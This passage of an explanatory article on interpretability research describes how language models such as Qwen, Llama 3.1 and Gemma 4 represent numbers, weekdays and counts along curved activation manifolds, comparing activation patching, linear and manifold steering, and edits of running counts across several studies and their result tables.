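where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers. In a simplified version, f₁ and f₂ are both the base-10 logarithm. The pair (60, 10) is then at (1.78, 1) and the pair (3, 10) is at (0.48, 1). The first number is larger wherever the first coordinate exceeds the second, so a straight line across the plane separates the two possible answers. The circles used for addition would not help here. On a circle with period 10, for example, 60 and 10 are at the same point.

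The comparison in layer 14 comes only from the sum of many neurons, as in GPT-2. Individual neurons do not simply test which side of this line a point is on. One is active when the second number is larger, but only for part of the range, and another just marks a range.

### Why the model answers 3

Suppose researchers run Qwen on the pair (60, 10), then patch the first number's size into a run on (3, 10). Qwen's answer to the second prompt changes from 10 to 3. If the patch had carried over the number itself, the answer would have been 60.

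In the simplified version, the patch moves the point from (0.48, 1) to (1.78, 1), which is on the side where the first number is larger. The model then selects the first position and outputs the number there, which is still 3. The size along u therefore determines the result of the comparison but doesn't supply the digits of the answer.

Hindupur and colleagues measured this on 400 new prompts with two-digit numbers. The two prompts in each patch differed in only one number. For instance, patching u from (99, 61) into (12, 61) made the model answer 12. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), scored on the first digit of the answer.

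| What the patch replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction u, at the first number | 0.94 | – |
| Direction v₁, in the copying head's output | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Direction v₂, at the second number | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| v₁ and v₂, patched separately | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂, after the copying | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The whole activation after layer 14 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
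| The answer direction, after layer 15 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The plane has two dimensions out of 3,584, yet patching it works almost as well as patching the whole activation. When the prompts differ only in the second number, changing the size of the first has no effect, as expected.

Patches along single directions scored almost the same whether the team checked the complete answer or only its first digit. But when the team replaced the whole layer 13 activation at the second number, the first digit was right in 98% of cases and the complete number in only 11.5%. For example, patching from (55, 70) into (55, 33) gave 30, which has the first digit of 33 and the last digit of 70. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so the activation at the last digit includes that digit as well as the number's size, while the straight direction carries the size without the digit.

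Replacing the whole activation at the first number gave the predicted first digit in only 7% of cases, while replacing only its part along u succeeded in 94%. This gap is a reason for caution. Distributed alignment search (DAS) chose u for its ability to produce the predicted answer, so the patch might work partly by a route that the model doesn't normally use. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction, but both searches could have found the same route. v₂ is better evidence because PCA found it without using the model's answers.

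The team also traced the patch's effect through 12 neurons, six in each of the two MLPs, chosen for their estimated influence on the answer. When they patched the plane but held these neurons at their original values, the patch worked far less often. This connects the plane to the comparison, but the experiments mostly show that patching the directions is enough to change the answer. The model may be able to make the same comparison without them.

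### Three numbers, and numbers with units

Given three numbers, Qwen appears to record at each new number whether it is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 20, it would record "yes" at 70 and "no" at 20. An attention head in layer 20 then attends to the largest number, and the activation at the last token represents that number's position in the list. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model selects the most recent "yes", but they haven't worked out how the head finds it.

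At the third number, the sizes of all three numbers lie along separate directions, and neurons compare them within limited ranges, as before. The evidence is weaker than for pairs. When the prompts differed in the first or second number, patches at the third number rarely changed the answer, so the team measured how far each patch shifted the logits towards the predicted answer. Even by that measure, patching the second number's size there had little effect, probably because the model had already compared the first two numbers.

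Units make comparison harder. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* describes tests in which Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models chose between quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. In base-10 logarithms, subtracting the second quantity from the first gives 1.96 for the numerals and −2 for the units. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. A model that converted both quantities to one scale would need only this sum.

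For close pairs, the exact sum explained 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3 4B preferred one quantity, partly because the sum hardly varies among these pairs. Two cruder cues, whether the first numeral was larger and whether the first unit was larger, still explained 76%. Patching subspaces for the numeral difference and the unit difference also changed the answers more effectively than patching each quantity's size on a common scale. So even if models compare bare numbers by their positions along a line, they don't necessarily put all quantities on such a line before comparing them.

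### Splitting the curve in a small model

If a line is enough for comparison, the rest of the curve might serve another purpose. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) tested this in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* with a small model they trained. The model has one attention layer and no MLP. It reads a sequence of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, outputs the largest so far, with an accuracy above 99.9%.

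The model learns a 128-dimensional vector for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. The attention weights depend directly on dot products between these vectors, and the output is a weighted average of the vectors. Each vector must therefore attract attention when its number is the largest and also let the decoder identify that number.

The learned vectors lie on a curve stretched along one main direction, which accounts for 70% of the variance. Position along this direction rises almost steadily with the number. The team calls the part of a vector along this direction the order component and the perpendicular remainder the readout component. They patched the two parts separately.

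Suppose the largest number so far is 300, and the patch comes from the vector for 700. The next large number in the sequence is 500.

- If the patch replaces only the order component, the model should keep answering 300 even after 500 appears, because 300 now competes as if it were 700.
- If the patch replaces only the readout component, the model should answer 700 at first but switch to 500 when it appears, because the patched number still competes as 300.

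The results below are averages over positions in 500 test sequences. "Order" means the patched number still won the comparison after a larger one had appeared, and "identity" means the model named the number from the patch.

| What the patch replaced | Order transferred | Identity transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Order component | 40% | under 1% |
| Readout component | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

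The 40% is low partly because the test was hard. The number that supplied the patch was only five higher than the largest competitor in the sequence, so some comparisons were close. In these, the patched number usually had the highest attention score, but the model still spread its attention over other numbers, and its output didn't follow the patch.

A second experiment gave a clearer result for order. The researchers replaced the largest number with a decoy that was smaller than an earlier number, then patched in the original number's order component. The model named the decoy in 87% of cases. This matches Qwen's answer of 3, where the model also treated a small number as the larger one and gave that number's own value.

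Control patches along other directions transferred neither order nor identity, but this may be because they were much smaller. They moved the vector by only 1.1 or 2.2 units on average, compared with 12.5 for the order component.

The small model also shows that a probe can point in the wrong direction. A linear probe predicted the number from its vector with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the order direction. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a more extreme case in small transformers trained to convert numbers to other bases. Given the number 255, the base 16 and the position 1, the model should produce the digit 15. At the token for the position, a probe could read the result of an intermediate division with an R² of 0.96. But when they patched what the output tokens read from that token, changing the requested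 position affected the answer and changing the number or the base did not, so this route didn't carry the result of the division.

### Why order alone is not enough

Hindupur and colleagues also proved why a model of this kind can't rely on the order component alone. If the current number is 300 and the largest so far is 700, the model must attend more to 700 than to 300 itself. With E(n) as the vector for n, this requires

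E(300) · E(700) > E(300) · E(300)

The inequality can hold only if the vector for 700 is longer than the vector for 300. The same applies to every other pair, so larger numbers must have longer vectors. The theorem shows that the solution with the shortest vectors for a given margin between neighbours puts them all on one ray from the origin.

However, a model can't output the correct number based only on position along such a ray. The decoder ranks the possible answers by their dot products with the vector it receives, and changing only that vector's length doesn't change the ranking. The vectors for different numbers must therefore also differ in direction.

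This doesn't mean they have to form a curve. A straight line that misses the origin also works. Let each number a have the vector (a, 1), and let the decoder use (2j, −j²) for the candidate answer j. The score is

2aj − j² = a² − (a − j)²

which is highest when j = a. For a = 3, the candidates 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The constant second coordinate is enough to identify the number, with no curvature at all.

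The proof also assumes that all attention goes to one number and that the decoder has no bias terms, which are fixed amounts added to each answer's score. When the researchers trained a version whose decoder could in principle read numbers from a ray, it still learned much the same curve. The theorem therefore explains why order and identity need different information, but not the shape that training produces.

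The straight direction depends more clearly on how the model compares numbers. In another version, attention scores depended on the distance between two vectors instead of their dot product. That model still reached 96.3% accuracy, but its main direction accounted for only 2.7% of the variance and no longer followed the order of the numbers.

### Crystal or clay

Hindupur and colleagues contrast two views of a representation manifold. On the crystal view, the manifold is a single object, and an intervention has to respect its shape. On the clay view, different operations use different parts of the manifold, and an intervention can change one part without affecting the others. For example, one operation might use only the manifold's projection onto a line, while another uses the remainder.

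Patching u in Qwen reliably changes which number wins the comparison, even though the edit takes the activation off the curve. The patched activation combines the size of 60 with the remaining information about 3, a combination that no real number has. This result conflicts with a strict crystal view, on which such an edit should disrupt the comparison, and it shows that a curve doesn't always have to be moved as a whole. But to make the model answer 60, researchers would also have to change the information it uses to write the digits.

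Other operations use more of the curve. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads rotate the whole curve of character counts to compare it with the line width. Goodfire argues that steering along the curve controls weekdays, which form a loop, better than steering in a straight line. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves and rotations in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 4B on four tasks, including numeric size and the depth of nested brackets. They found tidy curves mainly where a token by itself determines the value, and how the models used the geometry varied between architectures.

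The best evidence for the clay view comes from the small model, where the researchers patched both components and each mainly changed its own operation. In Qwen, the tests of single directions changed the size, but none changed the remainder alone. If Qwen also uses separate components for the two operations, patching everything except u at the first number should leave the comparison unchanged. Moving u while the model adds two numbers would be another useful test, because a direction that matters only for comparison should have little effect on the sum.

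## Steering along the curve or in a straight line

Pushing along one straight direction was enough to change which of two numbers Qwen treated as larger. Naming a value is harder than comparing sizes, because the model has to tell 63 from 62 and 64. In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether an activation has to follow the curve from one value to another for the model's answers to pass through the values in between. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

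### Two paths between the same averages

The team asked questions whose answer is a weekday, a month, a letter or an age, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They grouped the activations by the correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both belong to the Wednesday group. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaged each group, and fitted a spline that passes exactly through every average. For weekdays and months, the spline closes into a loop.

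The spline is a function s that turns a coordinate u into an activation. For ages and letters, u is the value's place in the sequence, and for weekdays and months it is the angle around the loop. Let h₀ and h₁ be the averages for the starting value and the target, let u₀ and u₁ be their coordinates, and let t run from 0 to 1. Linear steering uses

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

and manifold steering uses

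h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

Halfway from age 36 to age 91, linear steering gives the mean of the average activations for those two ages, while manifold steering gives the point on the curve for age 63.5.

On the clock, the straight path from 12 to 6 runs through the centre of the circle and is at (1 − 2t, 0). Suppose the model scores each hour by the dot product of the activation and that hour's own point. An hour at angle θ then scores

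(1 − 2t) cos θ

While t is below ½, 12 o'clock has the highest score. At t = ½, the centre, every hour scores 0, and just past it 6 o'clock has the highest score. The answer therefore switches from 12 to 6 o'clock without passing through 3 o'clock or any other hour, while on the circular path each hour along the way has the highest score in turn.

The problem is milder for values that are closer together. Halfway along the straight path from 12 to 4, the activation points towards 2 o'clock but is only half the normal distance from the centre. The model would still give 2 o'clock the highest probability, but by a smaller margin than usual.

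### Ages from 10 to 100

The numeric test used prompts such as "Alice is 34 years old. Bob is 5 years older than Alice", followed by a question about Bob's age. The 909 prompts had answers from 10 to 100, which gave 91 averages, one for each answer.

Before steering, the team fitted a second curve, this one to the model's outputs. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every age and pooled all other tokens into one entry. They averaged the lists for prompts with the same correct answer, took square roots so that ordinary distance would be a sensible measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and fitted a spline. This "behaviour manifold" describes the model's outputs without intervention.

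The distance between two ages along the activation curve correlated almost perfectly (0.999) with their distance along the output curve. The straight-line distance between the same activations correlated with distance along the output curve at only 0.36, so it is a poor guide to how differently the model answers.

The steering test used up to 50 pairs of values per task. For each pair, the team set the activation to each of 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved steadily through neighbouring values along the curve but jumped between distant values along the straight line, an effect the team calls teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single value. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a straight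 path from Monday to Friday that makes the model predict tokens that aren't weekdays.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the team compared each one with the nearest point on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

d(p, q) = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

Here p is the steered output and q is the natural one. The sum, or overlap, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no tokens. The "energy" of a path is the total of these distances over its 50 points, so a path with lower energy produces more natural outputs.

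| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy along the straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Correlation with output distance, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distance, in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

On average, the energy was about 2.8 times lower along the curve than along the straight line. Dividing the energy by the 50 points gives a typical overlap with a natural output, which for ages was about 0.90 along the curve and 0.76 along the straight line. For weekdays it was 0.99 and 0.98, so even the straight path gave mostly natural-looking outputs.

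The energy also doesn't measure whether a path visits the values in order. Suppose a path holds the model at Monday for half its length, splits the probability evenly between Monday and Thursday at one point, and stays at Thursday for the rest. If the natural outputs put nearly all the probability on one day, only the split adds to the energy, with an overlap of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and a distance of 0.35. This is about the same as manifold steering's total of 0.34 for weekdays, although the path skips Tuesday and Wednesday. The evidence that the curve keeps the values in order comes from the plots of the outputs.

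### A fairer straight line

Besides following different paths, the two methods replaced different amounts of the activation. Manifold steering replaced only the 64 PCA dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with a mixture of averages, which removed any other information specific to the prompt. Some of the difference in energy could come from this loss.

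In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) confined both methods to 64 dimensions, using the same four tasks and the same layer in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The spline's advantage almost vanished. For weekdays, the energy was 0.1014 along the straight line and 0.1011 along the spline, on a scale that isn't comparable with the one above. For ages, the spline did slightly worse, at 0.208 against 0.188 for the straight line.

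Neither method steered the model well in these tests, so this isn't a clean refutation. A weekday was the most likely next token at only 4% to 5% of the points on the weekday paths. For ages, the figures were 41% for the straight line and 48% for the spline.

The finding about order held up better. The spline led the model through 95% of the ages between the start and the target. The output probabilities changed by a total of 8.1 along the spline and 0.54 along the straight line, on a scale where two outputs with nothing in common are 1 apart. A large total is expected for the spline, because two ages picked at random are about 30 years apart and a path through 30 different answers has to change the output many times. A single jump would give a small total like the straight line's. Oozeer and colleagues instead interpret the spline's large total as a sign that it overshoots.

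So steering along the curve seems to matter for visiting the values in order. We won't know how much more natural it makes the individual outputs until someone repeats the original test with both methods replacing the same dimensions.

### Recovering the curve from the answers

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which they call pullback. They chose a path along the output curve, such as from 36 to 91 through the ages in between, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and didn't use the activation curve as a target. If the shape of the activation curve matters for the answers, the search should bend the path towards that curve.

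They scored the result with an R² that is 1 if the path found by the search lies exactly on the manifold steering path.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path found from the outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The search moved towards the curve in every task, but for ages, the numeric case, it recovered less than half of the variation, so ages give the weakest evidence that the outputs determine the curve. They also give the strongest evidence that the geometry is curved, because straight-line distances match the outputs worst in that task.

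The set-up favours agreement between the path found by the search and the manifold steering path in two ways. The search could change only the first 32 of the 64 PCA dimensions used to fit the curve, so it couldn't find a path outside them. The R² also counts only the directions in which the manifold steering path varies, so detours in other directions don't lower it. The straight line had the same advantages and still scored lower, so the bending is real, but other activation paths might produce the same answers.

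### A grid that exists only in the prompt

The model learned the order of weekdays and ages in training. To test a structure it could not have learned in training, the team arranged unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", on a 5 × 5 grid. Each prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words in which every word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model never saw the grid itself, but after enough words it predicted neighbours of the current word. Earlier researchers had shown that the activations then take on the layout of the grid.

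The team averaged the activations for each place on the grid and fitted a smooth surface with one coordinate for the row and one for the column. Moving along the row coordinate shifted the model's predictions from row to row and left the column almost unchanged, and the column coordinate did the opposite. Straight-line steering again made the predictions jump between the endpoints. The method also worked on a 9 × 9 cylinder, where one of the coordinates wraps around.

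Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from how often words appear together in ordinary text. Nothing in ordinary text puts "film" next to "rain" on a grid, as the prompt in this experiment does, so the model must also be able to build such a geometry from a single prompt and use it for its predictions.

### Seven steps around the week

A spline gives an activation for every point between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the model uses it. Wurgaft's team found that the model's answers changed smoothly along the curve, which suggests that the points in between have a meaning. In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim challenged this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

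In one experiment, researchers used sentences that mention a weekday but don't require the model to predict one, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation of the word "Monday" around the loop at a constant speed, at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how the model's predictions after the full stop changed. The predictions hardly changed while the activation was near one of the seven days, then changed quickly as it moved to the next, so a full turn produced seven steps.

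The researchers also calculated how strongly a very small push affects layer 28. In Llama 3.1 8B, a push along the loop had 3.7 times as much effect between two days as it did at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. When they combined pushes in all directions, the ratios fell to 1.12 in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL.

Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to lie where small changes have little effect. This suggests that the loop connects seven separate states and most of its length is unused. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands these stable regions, so low sensitivity doesn't prove that an activation is normal. When they removed the weekday names from the model's possible outputs, the seven peaks got smaller but remained, so the pattern isn't only a result of those names being separate tokens.

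The different layers explain why the earlier experiment looked smooth. At layer 28, only about three layers are left before the output, so a change in the activation translates fairly directly into a change in probabilities. After layer 2, many more layers can pull an intermediate point towards the nearest day. A toy rule shows the effect. Let x be the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and let each layer replace x with

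3x² − 2x³

Starting from 0.4, one layer gives 0.35, still clearly between Monday and Tuesday, but five layers give 0.03, which is nearly Monday. Starting from 0.6, five layers end just as close to Tuesday. The same edit would therefore look smooth if made just before the output but like a step if made five layers earlier.

The measurements in Llama fit this account. After an edit at layer 2, the contrast between the days and the gaps grew from layer to layer. The team also repeated the test on Wurgaft's questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Moving the starting day at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, while moving the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth one.

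### What lies between two days

Even though the output changes in steps, the gaps between days could represent something else, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases like "early morning" move a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous day, and later times move it towards the next. If the loop represented time continuously, Monday at midnight would lie halfway between two days.

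Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that gave one of 22 clock times and a day. A whole day spans about 51° of the loop, so late evening should lie up to about 25° from the middle of its day. The largest shift was 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the loop.

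They then took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, and calculated the average hour the model predicted. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size along the difference between "early" and "late" activations, with the part along the loop removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use a day's position on the loop to predict the time.

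Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", less certainty moved the activation inwards, towards the centre of the loop. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence fully committed to one day, but it still pointed towards one of the two. (For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.)

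An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B is compatible with this. The model was less certain when questions added more days, and the averages for the harder questions formed separate loops, stacked roughly in a cylinder. Moving around three of the four loops kept the days in order, and answers were less certain on the loops for harder questions. In both studies, certainty varies in a different direction from the order of the days.

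The last test checked whether anything in ordinary text occupies the gaps. The researchers took about 33,000 short web excerpts that end in a weekday and projected the activations onto the plane of the loop. The gaps at first looked well filled, because the typical scatter within one weekday was 0.65 times the loop's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

Most of that scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. Replacing the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracting the average of the seven activations, removed this shift. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven separate groups with few activations between them.

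### Ages, character counts and other long scales

We would expect weekdays to have separate states, since there are only seven and no word for anything in between. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour for later work, and nobody has yet repeated their tests on ages or character counts.

As with weekdays, the model has to give a discrete answer for ages, in this case a whole number, so steps would not be surprising. Even leaving aside the late layer, Wurgaft's results can't show whether there are steps, because 50 points on a path that covers about 30 years on average are 0.6 years apart, too far to show a separate step for each year. Whether the gaps between the measured averages have a meaning also matters less for long scales, because the averages are so close together that the curve mostly leads from one real value to the next.

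The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more likely to be continuous. Attention heads only estimate the count, so ordinary text should produce activations at many points between the averages for 42 and 43, as well as at the averages themselves. No one has yet tested this with an intervention.

The closest available evidence concerns the mean that a model infers from a list of numbers. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long series of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activations for different means lay along a smooth curve.

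The team then tried to change the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activation in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 eventually centred the predictions on 500, but made them much more spread out than the values in the series. Moving it along a spline kept the predictions' standard deviation near 100. The intermediate points have a clear meaning here because the model can infer a mean of 500 or 537 from a real series, whereas there is no day between Monday and Tuesday.

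Probes gave similar evidence of continuity. The team trained one probe for each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between its neighbours. Steering with directions from these probes, instead of from the average activations, preserved the spread only between about 300 and 500. The steering used activations from the last layer, so it has the same weakness as the weekday experiment at layer 28.

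The model left the curve when its estimate changed. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, Sarfati and colleagues switched the series to a mean of 700. The predicted mean moved quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model passed through a state of high uncertainty that lies off the curve for a standard deviation of 100. That curve shows where the model settles for each mean, and steering along it produces a change that new numbers wouldn't cause.

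### Steering towards weekdays in free text

The experiments described so far measured the probability of a single token. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested whether curves help with longer text. They gave instruction-tuned models requests unrelated to weekdays, sampled points from a weekday representation, mixed them into the activations, and let the models write. Another language model judged whether the text mentioned a weekday, was fluent and followed the request. The combined score, which has a maximum of 2, also increases with the variety of days mentioned.

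They fitted the spline with Wurgaft's code and compared it to single directions and to flat subspaces centred on the average weekday activation. They also tried asking the model to mention a weekday. The table gives the best result of each type for three of the four models.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Spline, fitted to all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
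| Spline, with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |

Appapogu and colleagues fitted the flat subspaces without some of the days, so the fair comparison is with the spline that was also fitted with days left out. That spline performs as well as the best flat subspace in Gemma and worse in the other two models. A single direction is clearly not enough for weekdays, but following the curve gives no reliable improvement over using a flat subspace that contains it.

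However, the task doesn't require what the spline seems to be good at. Any weekday would be acceptable, and the score doesn't measure whether a particular point on the curve produced the intended day.

### Paths without labelled values

Fitting a spline requires a label for every prompt, the correct order of the values, and a decision about whether they form a loop. Researchers can easily supply these for a known quantity such as age, but not for one they haven't identified yet. Some earlier methods steer without fitting a curve through labelled averages. *Curveball Steering* (2026), for example, describes moving in a straight line within a nonlinear coordinate system.

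Oozeer and colleagues instead learned the geometry from the model's outputs. They trained a small network, the encoder φ, to turn each activation into a short vector, so that the distance between two vectors matches the difference between the model's output probabilities for the corresponding prompts. The method requires a list of the possible answer tokens, such as the seven weekday names, but not their order or labels for individual prompts.

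To steer, they divide the route between two activations into small steps and search for the route with the smallest total length

L = Σ √(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²)

where Δ is one step, J is the matrix that says how φ changes when the activation changes slightly, and ε is a small constant. A step that alters the model's answer is expensive, and a step that leaves it alone costs almost nothing. This way of measuring length differently at each point is called a Riemannian metric, and the shortest path under it is a geodesic. With J as the identity matrix, every direction costs the same and the shortest path is a straight line.

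| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy: labelled spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy: learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Probability of the target at the end: line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the target at the end: learned path | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

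The learned path was far more natural for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. It also gave the target more probability in every task, mostly because the learned method replaced the whole activation, while the line and the spline replaced only 64 dimensions. A straight line that replaced the whole activation would end at the same point and give the target the same probability. For weekdays and some of the months tests, the team also trained encoders on only the 64 dimensions, and those learned paths did no better than the straight line.

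The comparison of energies also omits the straight line through the full activation. For weekdays, the team checked the encoder against an exact calculation through the last layers of Llama, and the two resulting paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. But both searches start from the straight line, so the paths would also be similar if neither search moved far from it.

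For numbers, the labelled curve still has a clear advantage. The learned path reliably reached the right age, but it passed through only 14% of the ages between the start and the target, compared with 95% for the labelled spline.

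## Editing a running count in gpt-oss and Gemma 4

The steering experiments on ages changed an answer just before the model wrote it. A running count is harder to edit, because the model updates it at every item and may be able to rebuild it from the text. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only on one prompt. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tried to change a count of identical items in newer open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters.

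### Counting a row of letters

The prompt shows a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asks how many times "a" occurs. The model must reply with a single integer. The items are identical, so none of them shows the count so far.

Models count reliably only up to a certain length. Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact answer most of the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median change in capacity from reasoning before answering was zero.

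They examined the internal activity of six models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 4 26B, Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.6 35B and Llama 3.3 70B. All six answered without reasoning first. For lengths within the model's capacity, linear probes on the last token predicted the count with an R² of at least 0.94 at each of the four depths tested. Just beyond that capacity, the shallowest probe's prediction still rose with the true count, but more slowly, and the deepest probe's prediction fell.

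*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced a similar failure to a single MLP in a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. The model answers "8" for a list of ten apples, although a probe can read the correct count almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The MLP in layer 14 makes "8" the leading answer, and deleting its output changes the answer.

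### Editing only the last token

Dai and Fan first moved the last token's activation along the probe's direction towards other counts. The answer almost never changed, even though some of these edits were large. In one model, an edit of twenty items moved the activation 57% of the distance between the real activations for the two counts.

The last token holds the answer by the end of the network. Copying its whole final-layer activation from another prompt transferred the first token of that prompt's answer in all 20 trials per model. But copying only the part along the probe's direction never transferred the answer. Rotating a pair of directions with period 10, like the Fourier features used in addition, changed at most 6 of 180 answers per model and never produced the intended digit.

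Probe directions are sometimes more effective than this. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), steering along one made InternVL2 1B, a small vision-language model, more accurate at counting items in pictures. Accuracy rose by about 6 to 8 percentage points on two of the four test sets.

### Shifting the count at every item

The next experiment changed the count at the items themselves, where the model builds it up. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the tenth "a" has the same activation however many items follow, and a single run on a long sequence provides an activation for every count. Dai and Fan took the main directions along which these activations change as the count rises. These directions span a subspace of 8 to 32 dimensions, depending on the model.

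With hᵢ as the activation at item i, and R as the subspace, the edit is

h_new = hᵢ + R Rᵀ(hᵢ₊δ − hᵢ)

The shift δ ranged from −8 to 8. For δ = 5, the tenth item received the fifteenth item's part of the subspace, the eleventh received the sixteenth's, and so on. Each edit was made at a single layer, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the sequence and continuing to the end. The score is the average change in the answer per item of shift, so 1 means the answer changes by the full shift and 0 means it doesn't change.

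| Model | Capacity | Layer edited | Change in answer per item | Random direction | Beyond capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42 | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
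| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first three models, the answer only partly followed the shift. At 0.43 per item, a shift of eight items moves the answer by about 3.4. Making the same edit only at the last token had almost no effect at these layers. Gemma's result is less clear than it looks, because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so the fair comparison is between 0.52 and 0.24.

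The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Edits at the earliest layer tested had no effect, presumably because later layers recomputed the count. Edits at late layers came too late, because the last token had already received the count.

The effect largely disappears once the sequence exceeds the model's capacity, which is about 36 items in gpt-oss-20b, 48 in gpt-oss-120b and 75 in Gemma. The last column covers sequences up to 25% longer than capacity. At these lengths in Gemma, random edits of the same size strongly shift the answer, so the activations still affect the output, but the count subspace no longer controls it.

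One weakness of this experiment is that count and token position rise together in a row of identical items. The subspace also accounts for between 64% and 99.9% of the variance among the item activations, so the edit changes much of what distinguishes one item from another. The answer might depend on the model's representation of position instead of a separate count.

### Continuing from another sequence's count

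A second intervention deals with this problem better. Suppose the model has read 20 items. The researchers replace the activations at the last few items with those from the end of a 28-item sequence, then add five new items. The model should answer 33 if it continues from the transplanted activations, or 25 if it counts the items in the text again.

Dai and Fan replaced the whole activation at each of these items in every layer from an early layer upwards. They used one set of sequences to choose the number of items and the starting layer, and another set to test those choices.

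- In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the last eight items from layer 8 upwards gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 of 13 cases, and an answer within one of it in 12. Replacing four items or fewer had no effect, and neither did starting at layer 9 or later.
- Gemma 4 26B needed twelve items and gave the predicted answer in 9 of 20 cases. It was right every time the transplanted count was no higher than the one it replaced. When the transplanted count was higher, the answer was off by one or more.
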